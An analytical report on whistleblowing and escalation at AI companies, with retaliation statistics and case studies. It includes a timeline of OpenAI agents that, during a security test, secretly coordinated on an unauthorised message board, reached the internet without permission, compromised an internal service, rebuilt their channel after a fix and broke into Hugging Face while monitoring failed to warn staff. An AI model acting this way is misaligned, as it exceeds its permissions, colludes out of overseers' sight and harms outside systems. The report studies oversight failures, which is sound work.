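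If the person who reported a concern agrees, reviewers could bring it back into open discussion by publishing it inside the company without her name. In the monitoring case, they might ask all the research teams whether anyone else has switched the software off. They would learn how common the problem was, and the manager would find it harder to work out who had complained.

### What a record is good for

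After the shootings in Tumbler Ridge, people disagreed about whether OpenAI's investigators had recommended calling the police and who had decided against it. A dated record of the recommendation, the decision and the reasons would have settled most of this. It might also have changed the decision, because executives may think harder about a refusal they have to sign than about letting the matter drop in a meeting.

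But records only help if people can read them. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out claiming attorney-client privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers secret, over discussions of reports and investigations. A company with such a policy could keep careful records but withhold them from an employee who later needs them in court. Executives who fear a lawsuit may also prefer to discuss a problem by telephone, which would leave later reviewers with less evidence than if the company had never tried to keep records.

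AIWI also wants companies to track how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation and how satisfied reporters are with the process. Anthropic has committed to monitoring and reviewing its system, and AIWI considers it the first frontier developer to do so publicly. If a company receives no reports all year, it may have no problems, or staff may not trust the channel. Distrust is more likely if nearly all the reports a company receives are anonymous.

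### False assurance

A written policy can mislead employees about how safe they are. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and rewards people who report fraud. In 2021, about 75% of the people whose cases succeeded had first reported the problem inside their company. But people who had first reported internally accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented.

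Most whistleblowers start inside the company, so those who do would make up most of the victims even if the two routes were equally risky. The second figure therefore sounds worse than it is. If 75% of all whistleblowers report internally first, the relative risk is (95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25), or about 6.3, meaning that people who went to their employer first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not.

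That estimate is rough. The 75% describes successful cases, and people whose cases failed may have behaved differently. These were also financial cases, and part of the gap exists because an employer can't punish someone it doesn't know has complained. Still, the estimate supports AIWI's advice to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern, even at a company with a good policy.

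Directors and the public may also wrongly assume, after reading a thirteen-page policy, that the company would hear about any serious danger. A board could test this by having someone submit a realistic but invented concern through the anonymous line, then timing the response and checking whether the concern reached the right expert. The board would have to warn one senior person in advance so that nobody stopped a real project because of the test.

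These objections don't justify having no channel. Without one, the engineer would depend entirely on the manager who switched off the monitoring, or would have to go straight to a regulator with a problem her own executives might have fixed quickly. But a channel is much less useful to her than it may appear if the company can't say who reads a safety report, how soon they must answer and how she can reach the board.

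### Confidential reporting in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those at other airlines.

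The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by creating a confidential reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which also does aviation research, began handling the reports in 1976. NASA has no power to punish pilots and doesn't run an airline.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant who sees something dangerous sends NASA a report with their name on it. Analysts with experience in aviation read it and may call the reporter for details. They then remove the identifying information and return the part of the form with the name on it to the reporter as proof of the report. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The remaining text can go into a public database, where airlines and researchers can learn from it.

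Pilots have a personal reason to take part. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine them or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot with another recent violation can't rely on it.

AI companies could copy several parts of this. The most valuable is probably having someone receive concerns who has technical knowledge, no stake in the product and no power over the career of the person raising them. The engineer could tell such a person about the monitoring without worrying that he was friends with her manager.

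Protection for honest mistakes would also help. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to punish people for raising a concern, but that promise does not cover the error being reported. If the engineer had switched the monitoring off herself and forgotten to switch it back on, she might restart it without telling anyone, and the company would never learn that one person could disable its monitoring for a month. A rule like the FAA's would make it safer for her to report the mistake, but it would not protect her manager, who acted deliberately.

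Anonymity would be harder to preserve at an AI company than in aviation. Many thousands of crews fly similar routes in similar aircraft, so a report about a missed altitude could have come from almost any of them. Perhaps a dozen people know the details of a particular training run. If an analyst removed everything that might identify the engineer, including the name of the software, the team and the dates, the report would be too vague to act on.

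AI companies would also find it difficult to share reports with each other, because a description of how a model escaped its monitoring may contain trade secrets or instructions for an attacker. Airlines compete on price and service, so they lose little by revealing that a chart is confusing. OpenAI still prohibits staff from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and cites national security as one reason. A neutral body could hold the full reports and publish only general warnings, but companies would have to trust it with their most sensitive information.

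Pilots also know more precisely what to report. A controller assigns an altitude, and the crew either keeps to it or doesn't. AI staff often disagree about whether a test result is alarming, so a larger share of their reports would be judgement calls. The aviation system is good at finding patterns in thousands of small errors, but NASA can't order anyone to fix them and relies on the FAA and the airlines to act. An AI reporting system with no regulator behind it might collect good warnings that companies were free to ignore.

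The Aviation Safety Action Program, another American aviation scheme, is a closer model for a dispute about a launch next week. Airline employees report problems to a small committee that usually includes an airline manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector. The three have to agree on what to do. An AI company could set up a similar panel with a compliance officer, a representative elected by staff and an outside evaluator who already has access to its systems. Most AI engineers have no union to choose or defend their representative, so the company would have to guarantee that person's job for a fixed term. If the panel could not agree on whether to switch the monitoring back on, the case could go straight to the board.

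## The evidence on escalation and whistleblowing

A panel like that would help only if employees brought it their concerns, someone acted on them, and the action prevented some harm. Most research on whether this happens comes from other industries, and few studies follow a concern from the first report to the result.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) compares how much employees used internal reporting systems with the legal trouble their employers had later. The records came from a firm that runs these systems for other companies. Companies with more internal reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and lower government fines, although a director might have taken a large number of reports as a bad sign.

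The result suggests that heavy use of a hotline often means staff trust it, but it doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Honest managers might both encourage complaints and break fewer laws, in which case the same hotline would do little at a company with dishonest managers. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of harm from AI, because a new kind of harm may not yet be illegal.

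### Do people speak up?

Nobody knows what share of employees report the serious dangers they notice, because those who stay silent usually leave no record. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied people who spoke up, drawing 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

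At least 27 of the 30 people worked for the organisation they reported, and most of these insiders were mid-level staff or executives. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, but at least a third also had a grudge. A manager who dismisses a warning because the employee is bitter may therefore be ignoring a real problem.

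Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of them, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on a report. Either figure could be as high as 83%, because in many cases Beri and Baker found too little evidence to tell. If doubt is about as common as fear, a company needs to show staff that earlier reports led to action, as well as promise not to punish people who report.

These figures cover only people who became well known and whose reports had some effect on the wrongdoing. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they could not include people who were ignored or who said nothing. The sample therefore can't show what makes someone speak up, since strong morals may have been just as common, at 87%, among colleagues who kept quiet.

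Fame could distort the retaliation figure even more. Between 57% and 67% of the sample suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal. Suppose 1,000 people blow the whistle and 200 suffer retaliation. Being fired makes a better news story, so suppose 4% of those 200 become famous, compared with 0.5% of the other 800. Eight of the twelve famous whistleblowers, or two-thirds, would then have suffered retaliation, although the true rate was one in five. The figure could also be too low, because anyone whose employer frightened them into dropping a complaint would not be on the list.

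There is less evidence about AI staff. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a US government-commissioned report that found workers at leading AI companies had significant safety concerns. They were willing to describe those concerns to outsiders, but this doesn't show how many had first told a manager.

AIWI designed an anonymous survey open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what they might want to report, what stops them and which channels they could use. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey, and AIWI promised to publish a report.

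The survey has to protect people who fear their employers while excluding people who only pretend to work at AI companies. Respondents needn't name their company, so AIWI relies partly on questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, a contradiction that a nervous employee might notice. Staff with a grievance are probably also more likely to take part. The survey can identify obstacles people face, but it can't establish how common they are across the industry.

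### Is it riskier to report internally?

An employee deciding where to take a concern may hear that over 90% of retaliation cases involve people who first reported inside their company. The figure was 95% in the SEC cases mentioned earlier. These figures seem like a strong reason to go straight to a regulator.

The figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting. If 950 of every 1,000 people who report wrongdoing start with their employer, and one in five suffers retaliation whichever route they choose, there would be 190 victims who started internally and 10 who did not. Internal reporters would make up 95% of the victims even though both routes were equally risky.

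To compare the risks, one needs to know how many people report internally in the first place. The answer changes a great deal with small differences in that number:

| Share of all reporters who start internally | Risk for internal reporters, if they are 95% of victims |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 times the risk for external reporters |
| 90% | 2.1 times |
| 95% | The same |
| 98% | 0.4 times |

The earlier estimate of about six times used 75% as the share of people who report internally, which is the figure from successful SEC cases. The share among everyone who raises a concern is probably higher. If an accountant points out a false invoice and her manager corrects it, she has reported internally without harm and has no reason to go to the SEC. Leaving out people like her makes internal reporting look more dangerous than it is. The true ratio could be well below six, or even below one.

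Sorting people into internal and external reporters is also misleading, because many are both. Someone might complain to her manager in March, speak to a newspaper in June and lose her job in July. She would count as someone who reported internally first, although she may have been fired because of the article.

Beri and Baker have published their dataset, so a researcher could compare retaliation rates between the 15 people who reported internally first and the 15 who reported externally first. With groups that small, a gap of 20 or 30 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A large company could produce much better evidence by comparing the pay, promotions and departures of everyone who used its reporting channel with those of similar colleagues over the two years after each report.

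AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern is still sensible, because it doesn't depend on which route is riskier.

### Does anyone act on what they report?

Of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample, 15 made their first report internally, but at least 25 made their last one to an outsider. So at least 10 of the 15 who began with their employer eventually gave up on reporting internally or decided it wasn't enough.

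The way the researchers found their cases all but guarantees that employers will look unresponsive, because an employee rarely becomes famous when the company listens and fixes the problem. The sample is therefore a good source on what people do after a company fails to act, but not on how often that happens.

AIWI looked at more than 70 cases from AI developers and other large technology companies and published 22. Six are about people who gave their names: Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, Frances Haugen of Facebook, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru of Google, Shane Jones of Microsoft, and Lukasz Krupski of Tesla. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company. Poulson spent about a month asking Google to explain Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine it was secretly building for China, and then resigned.

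This collection has the same bias as Beri and Baker's, because AIWI looked for people whose cases had become public. AIWI also relied on public information and did not contact the companies, so the companies' reasons for rejecting a concern may be missing. The six cases still count against the idea that whistleblowers go to the press as soon as they see a problem.

In the other 16 cases, insiders spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI concluded that in each of these cases, the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. For example, it reports that xAI's safety team raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material and that the company did not act on them. With a better channel, that warning might have reached a director.

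In another case, insiders revealed that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. A reporting channel would have helped less there, because senior people had presumably chosen that schedule.

Six of the 16 anonymous cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. These counts don't establish that the two companies treat concerns worse than others do. Journalists write about OpenAI often and may have more sources there, and a company whose staff are too frightened to speak to anyone would have no cases.

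Reporting a concern outside the company doesn't guarantee attention either. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. An award requires a successful case, which can take years, so the SEC didn't necessarily ignore the other tips. But Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort them. Each would have to sort 500 to 830 a year, or two or three every working day. An AI regulator would receive a similar number of tips, and fewer of its staff would be able to tell an alarming test result from a normal one.

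### Does speaking up reduce harm?

AIWI found that the company changed something in all six named cases, but the changes varied greatly. Google ended Project Dragonfly. Microsoft updated some safety features of Copilot Designer, the image generator Jones complained about, but kept it on the market. AIWI also says that Krupski's reports to regulators contributed to a recall of two million vehicles, and that Haugen's testimony helped shape online safety laws in Britain and the European Union.

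A company can easily meet the standard of "some form of company-level change" without making its product much safer, for example by adjusting a filter after bad press. The whistleblower's influence is also hard to separate from other causes. Legislators were already interested in social media before Haugen testified, and AIWI concedes that nobody knows how directly Kokotajlo's disclosures affected later bills. The vehicle recall would be the easiest case to test, because researchers could compare accident rates before and after it.

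Beri and Baker's sample gives some reason for pessimism about whether exposing a scandal reforms an organisation. At least two-thirds of the cases involved organisations that had already had another whistleblower, and at least 53% involved organisations that had another one later. But these organisations had a median of about 38,000 employees, so a second scandal may have had nothing to do with the first.

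Timing is a more serious problem for AI. In the 19 cases of sustained wrongdoing with a known end, the wrongdoing usually lasted about three years. Stopping a fraud after three years still limits the damage, but an AI company may train, release and replace several models in that time, and a single test can go badly wrong in a weekend.

### The warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI staff had about six weeks of warning before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on August 26, describe what staff noticed and how they responded.

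| Date | What staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | A security alert led on-call staff to agents in a cybersecurity test, who were communicating through the message board | The staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
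| July 5 | After agents overloaded an internal service, responders found that agents had also compromised it | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | Another security alert pointed to the same test | OpenAI began stopping the test and connected it to the break-in the next day |

The agents reached the internet again on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, still unaware that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

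The decision of June 27 is the hardest to understand. The people on call had correctly worked out that agents were communicating in an unintended way, but they let the test continue. OpenAI gives no reason in the part of its technical report that describes this decision. The models' task was to attack software, so signs of hacking may have looked like expected behavior. The staff may also have thought that stopping an expensive run was not up to them, or that somebody else already knew. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the report for containing essentially no employee reasoning. That omission matters because each explanation calls for a different remedy. Training would help people who misread the signs, but not those who understood them and lacked the authority to act.

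According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although an internal team had seen it in May and on-call staff had identified it in June. The leaders thought they were dealing with a security flaw in one service, and they fixed that flaw. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed this had solved the problem. The fix happened to wipe the message board, but the agents built a new one within days.

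It is not clear that anyone at OpenAI asked for the test to stop and was refused. The known facts look less like whistleblowing than like an earlier failure, in which several groups each knew something and nobody put it together. OpenAI attributes this to the agents' behaviour not fitting neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer might see unusual network traffic where a researcher who studies model behaviour would see agents cooperating against instructions. OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident. Its two accounts differ slightly on how much it got wrong: in one, some of the signs "should have" led to an earlier response, and in the other they "could have".

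#### What outsiders have established

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studied the agents but not these decisions. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own investigation. Nearly all the transcripts reviewed by the investigators, who came from METR and Redwood Research, dated from July 7 or later. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account of who saw what in May and June still relies on OpenAI's own statements.

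The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack, broke its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations. In a separate lawsuit, a public-interest law non-profit similarly claims that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

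The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different failures, because ignoring a sign means understanding it and carrying on anyway. OpenAI's account supports the claim that its leaders missed the signs in July. It doesn't settle whether the on-call staff, who investigated the June alert and made a decision about it, ignored or missed them. The allegation about growth would need other evidence, such as messages in which someone gave a deadline as a reason not to stop. The Attorney General complains that OpenAI has handed over little beyond public information and redacted correspondence, so the lawsuit may be the best chance of seeing such messages if they exist.

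*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it is working on the problem and that every major AI lab faces it. Other developers' models have attacked real systems during tests. But OpenAI's reply concerns how models behave and doesn't explain why a warning inside the company failed to reach the people in charge.

Hindsight makes the warnings look more obvious than they were. OpenAI's reports single out the June 27 alert because of what happened afterwards, but to judge the staff's response fairly, we would also need to know how many similar alerts came to nothing. Letting the test run was careless if on-call staff saw one such alert a month, but more forgivable if they saw twenty a day, though the alert system would then be at fault. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80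 times during testing. If many of those episodes happened before June and ended harmlessly, staff might have grown used to them.

#### Whether an earlier stop would have helped

Stopping the test on June 27 would have given OpenAI two weeks before the break-in, and would have disrupted its work far less than the two-week pause in training that followed the break-in. But when OpenAI did interrupt its tests in early July, it made repairs without understanding what the agents had been doing and lost control again within about a day of restarting. A stop in June might have ended the same way unless the on-call staff had also told the leaders about the message board.

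A warning in late May could have done more good because the model that led the attack was still in training. OpenAI later found that the training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the incident, such as cheating by probing systems the model was not supposed to touch. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common as training went on. If the team's observation had reached someone who could change the training, OpenAI might have ended up with a less dangerous model as well as a better-guarded test.

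OpenAI now relies more on software that reads the models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This incident may not be a fair test, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting the same behaviour. The estimated warning is also much shorter than the two weeks that the June alert provided.

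The company has also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Under its new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, the staff on duty in June would probably have had to pause the test, because they had confirmed the alert was real. The restart rule could be just as valuable. If the person who approved the July 7 restart had been required to first ask every team what it had seen the agents do, someone might have mentioned the message board.

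## Retaliation and legitimate discipline

OpenAI's new escalation rules will help only if staff feel safe following them. About five weeks after the company published its reports on the Hugging Face break-in, it fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation. The researchers think OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working closely with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that it does not fire people for raising concerns.

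### What retaliation means

*Retaliation* is harming someone because they raised a concern. The harm can be dismissal, a lost promotion, or a transfer to a job with nothing to do. Whoever ordered it must have known about the concern or relied on someone who did. Most disputes are about whether the concern was the reason for the harm.

To decide whether a company punished someone for raising a concern, one can ask how it would have treated someone who behaved in the same way but had never raised one. Suppose the engineer who discovered that her manager had switched off the monitoring software was fired because, while preparing her report, she copied the logs to her own laptop, against company rules. Her dismissal is ordinary discipline if the company fires everyone who copies logs, but it is retaliation if the company normally gives a warning, even though she did break the rule.

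A company may still have retaliated against an employee even if it proves that the employee broke a rule. But raising a concern can't make an employee immune from discipline, or someone about to be fired for theft could keep their job by filing a safety report.

An employer may also know about a complaint but act for another reason. Constangy's *Q and A on the recent controversy*, a law firm's blog post, discusses a company that fired a worker after his memo caused an outcry on social media. The firm argues that if the company fired him because of the outcry, it did not retaliate against him for a charge he had filed with the labour board. This argument works when the outcry and the complaint concern different things. If a company fires a researcher because her warning about a model reached the newspapers, it is hard to separate the publicity from the warning.

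### Why it is hard to prove

The company holds nearly all the evidence: the personnel file, the access logs and the messages in which managers discussed what to do. A dismissed employee usually loses access to their work email the same day. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. They also largely decide what the public learns about their dismissals.

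A company can also usually find another reason to discipline an employee who has raised a concern. Suppose an employee has a 3% chance each month of breaking some minor rule, such as leaving a confidential document on a shared drive. Over two years, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so a manager who searched the employee's records for grounds to dismiss them would have about an even chance of finding a genuine offence.

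Confidentiality rules are an especially useful pretext for retaliation because they are often justified. A stolen model design could help a rival or a hostile government. OpenAI had particular cause for worry in 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the authorities had arrested one of the company's engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. But almost any specific warning about an unreleased model contains confidential information. If an employee removes all of it, the warning becomes vague and the company can easily dismiss it.

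### Four tests an outsider can apply

*Timing* is the easiest to check. A dismissal soon after a complaint looks suspicious, but some will happen by coincidence. Suppose 200 employees raise safety concerns in a year, and the company dismisses 1% of its staff in any three months for ordinary reasons. Two of the 200 will lose their jobs within three months of speaking up even if nobody retaliates. If the company also retaliates against two others, outsiders will see four suspicious dismissals, only two of them retaliatory. Timing is even less informative for safety researchers, because raising concerns is part of their job and any dismissal will come soon after one. The date the company began collecting evidence would be more revealing. If a breach is a year old and the file on it dates from the week after the complaint, the company needs to explain why it waited.

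*Comparable treatment* comes closest to directly testing why an employee was disciplined. In November 2019, Google dismissed four employees for what its security team called clear and repeated violations of data security policy. Jeffrey Hirsch, a law professor who had worked for the National Labor Relations Board, asked in Fortune (2019) whether Google had fired other employees who did the same things. If not, he said, it would probably have to reinstate the four and give them back pay. According to BuzzFeed News, an internal memo suggested that they had looked at information that was outside the scope of their jobs and was later leaked. All four denied leaking. Google's spokesperson did not specify which policies they had broken, so nobody outside the company could identify the employees to compare them with.

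This test can fail if the company chooses whom to investigate. Suppose 100 employees use a forbidden messaging app and ten of them work on safety. If security staff check only those ten phones, the company can fire all ten and truthfully say that it treated everyone it caught alike. The test therefore has to cover whom the company investigates as well as how it punishes those it catches.

The other tests concern how the company reached its decision. A *documented process* includes a specific written allegation, a chance for the employee to answer it before the decision, and written reasons that name the rule. Writing these things down takes an honest company little effort, so it is fair to wonder why one would not, though a careful manager with a bad motive could also produce thorough records. *Independence of the investigator* means that the investigator is not someone whose decisions the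 employee had criticised, and that no such person controls the investigator's career.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020, she and several co-authors wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions, such as learning who had criticised the paper, and said she would work out a leaving date if Google refused. She also emailed a group of colleagues to complain about how the company treated women and minorities. In early December, Google told her it accepted her resignation, with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

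Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had sent the paper for internal review only a day before it was due, although Google required two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. Some of Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice, and that reviewers normally looked for trade secrets, not missing references. If they were right, Google applied an unusual standard to a paper that criticised a technology important to its business.

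Google's best argument is that Gebru gave it an ultimatum, and an employer may accept any employee's offer to leave. But Gebru had proposed agreeing on a date, and the reason Google gave for ending her employment immediately was that parts of her email to colleagues were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. That email was itself a complaint, so outsiders can't tell whether Google objected to its content, or only to its tone or to a manager discouraging her colleagues.

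Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to review what had happened. The company conducted the review itself and did not publish the findings. In February 2021, it fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company. As her case illustrates, an employee may have to break a rule to gather evidence of retaliation. Settling Gebru's case would require knowing how Google handled other late papers, particularly papers favorable to its products, and how it responded to other employees' ultimatums.

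### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling very capable AI, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said he sent it to some directors after a security incident, and that the company then gave him a formal warning. By his account, the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He said he had removed anything sensitive, and that sharing safety ideas this way was normal at OpenAI.

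By his account, OpenAI told him that the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again. If true, that would settle the matter, because it almost exactly fits the definition of retaliation. OpenAI denied it, telling reporters that the security concerns he raised had not led to his departure. *OpenAI #8*, a blog post by thezvi from the same month, describes the details as true "at least according to Leopold".

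His story is specific, and he told it in public, where former colleagues could contradict him, but he also had an obvious interest in appearing as the victim. Nobody has published the document he shared or a record of the meeting, so outsiders can't tell whether the document contained a real secret. They also can't tell how OpenAI treated others who sought outside feedback.

### Non-disparagement and the "Right to Warn"

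A company can also silence people in advance. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign even though he risked losing equity worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

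OpenAI backed down after Vox reported on terms that let the company take back equity. Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that included the provision and had his signature. He may have signed them without reading every clause, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew.

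The terms fit the definition of retaliation poorly. They applied to everyone who left, including people who had never raised a concern, so OpenAI would pass the test of comparable treatment, which can't detect a rule that silences everyone equally.

On June 4, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Platformer reported in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

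VentureBeat reported that the signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and they would support open criticism. They would also not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

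That last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would judge whether the other routes had failed. An impatient employee could publish a secret, and the company could not undo the disclosure. The letter did say that people should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily. Still, a company could reasonably want somebody neutral to decide whether its channels had worked, and the independent body in the second principle could do that.

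OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and valued rigorous debate. Platformer complained that the signatories offered few details of what the company had done wrong. The lack of detail is a fair reason not to accept their general charge of recklessness, but it is poor evidence against them, because their complaint was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving details.

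### The executive who opposed a launch

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to the planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, point out that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not for anything she had raised.

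The second reason is unrelated to safety, and another person's interests are at stake. If the man's complaint was true, OpenAI had to act on it, and her recent opposition to a launch was no reason to wait. If it was false, someone who resented her objections may have found it convenient. Knowing when he complained would help a good deal, since a complaint made before she objected to the product could hardly be a response to her objection. It would also help to know who investigated the complaint and what happened to other managers after similar findings.

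None of this is public, and OpenAI has a good reason to keep much of it private, because publishing the file could expose a man who may have been mistreated. An investigator with access to the file might resolve the case in a few days. Without such an investigator, almost nobody could prove retaliation, as Sayidali and colleagues say, and nobody outside the company can rule it out.

### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

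The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation, and Wang had helped lead work on structured arguments that a system is safe. In 2025, all three co-wrote a paper on *monitorability*, meaning people's ability to catch dangerous behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning.

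On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) collect what each of the three posted online about the dismissals.

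| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He shared no secrets, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She clicked on the message by accident and told the executive within minutes |

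OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not identify the policies, the information or the people who received it.

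OpenAI's remarks to reporters are hard to reconcile. Forlini wrote that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the case against them. METR declined to comment.

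#### The leak and the phones

On September 1, The Information had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and concerns that it made the model harder to monitor. The three deny being the source. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits on designs that can't be monitored. That is a decent argument, although leakers don't always foresee the consequences. Secrecy can also serve safety, since news of a successful technique may encourage competitors to copy it.

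EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) summarises a further report from the Journal on October 22. According to that report, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered the app unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

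Greenblatt had co-written the independent report on the break-in, so the chats may have been about work OpenAI had asked Korbak to support. They may also have been about unreleased models. Free Press Journal describes a suspicion that the researchers had passed on model designs. The public has not seen the messages, and some may no longer exist.

Many people use disappearing messages as a precaution against hackers, so their use is weak evidence of a leak. But they were a poor choice for work this sensitive. If the researchers removed confidential details before sharing material, as they say Balesni did, a full record would have helped prove it.

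#### How the tests come out

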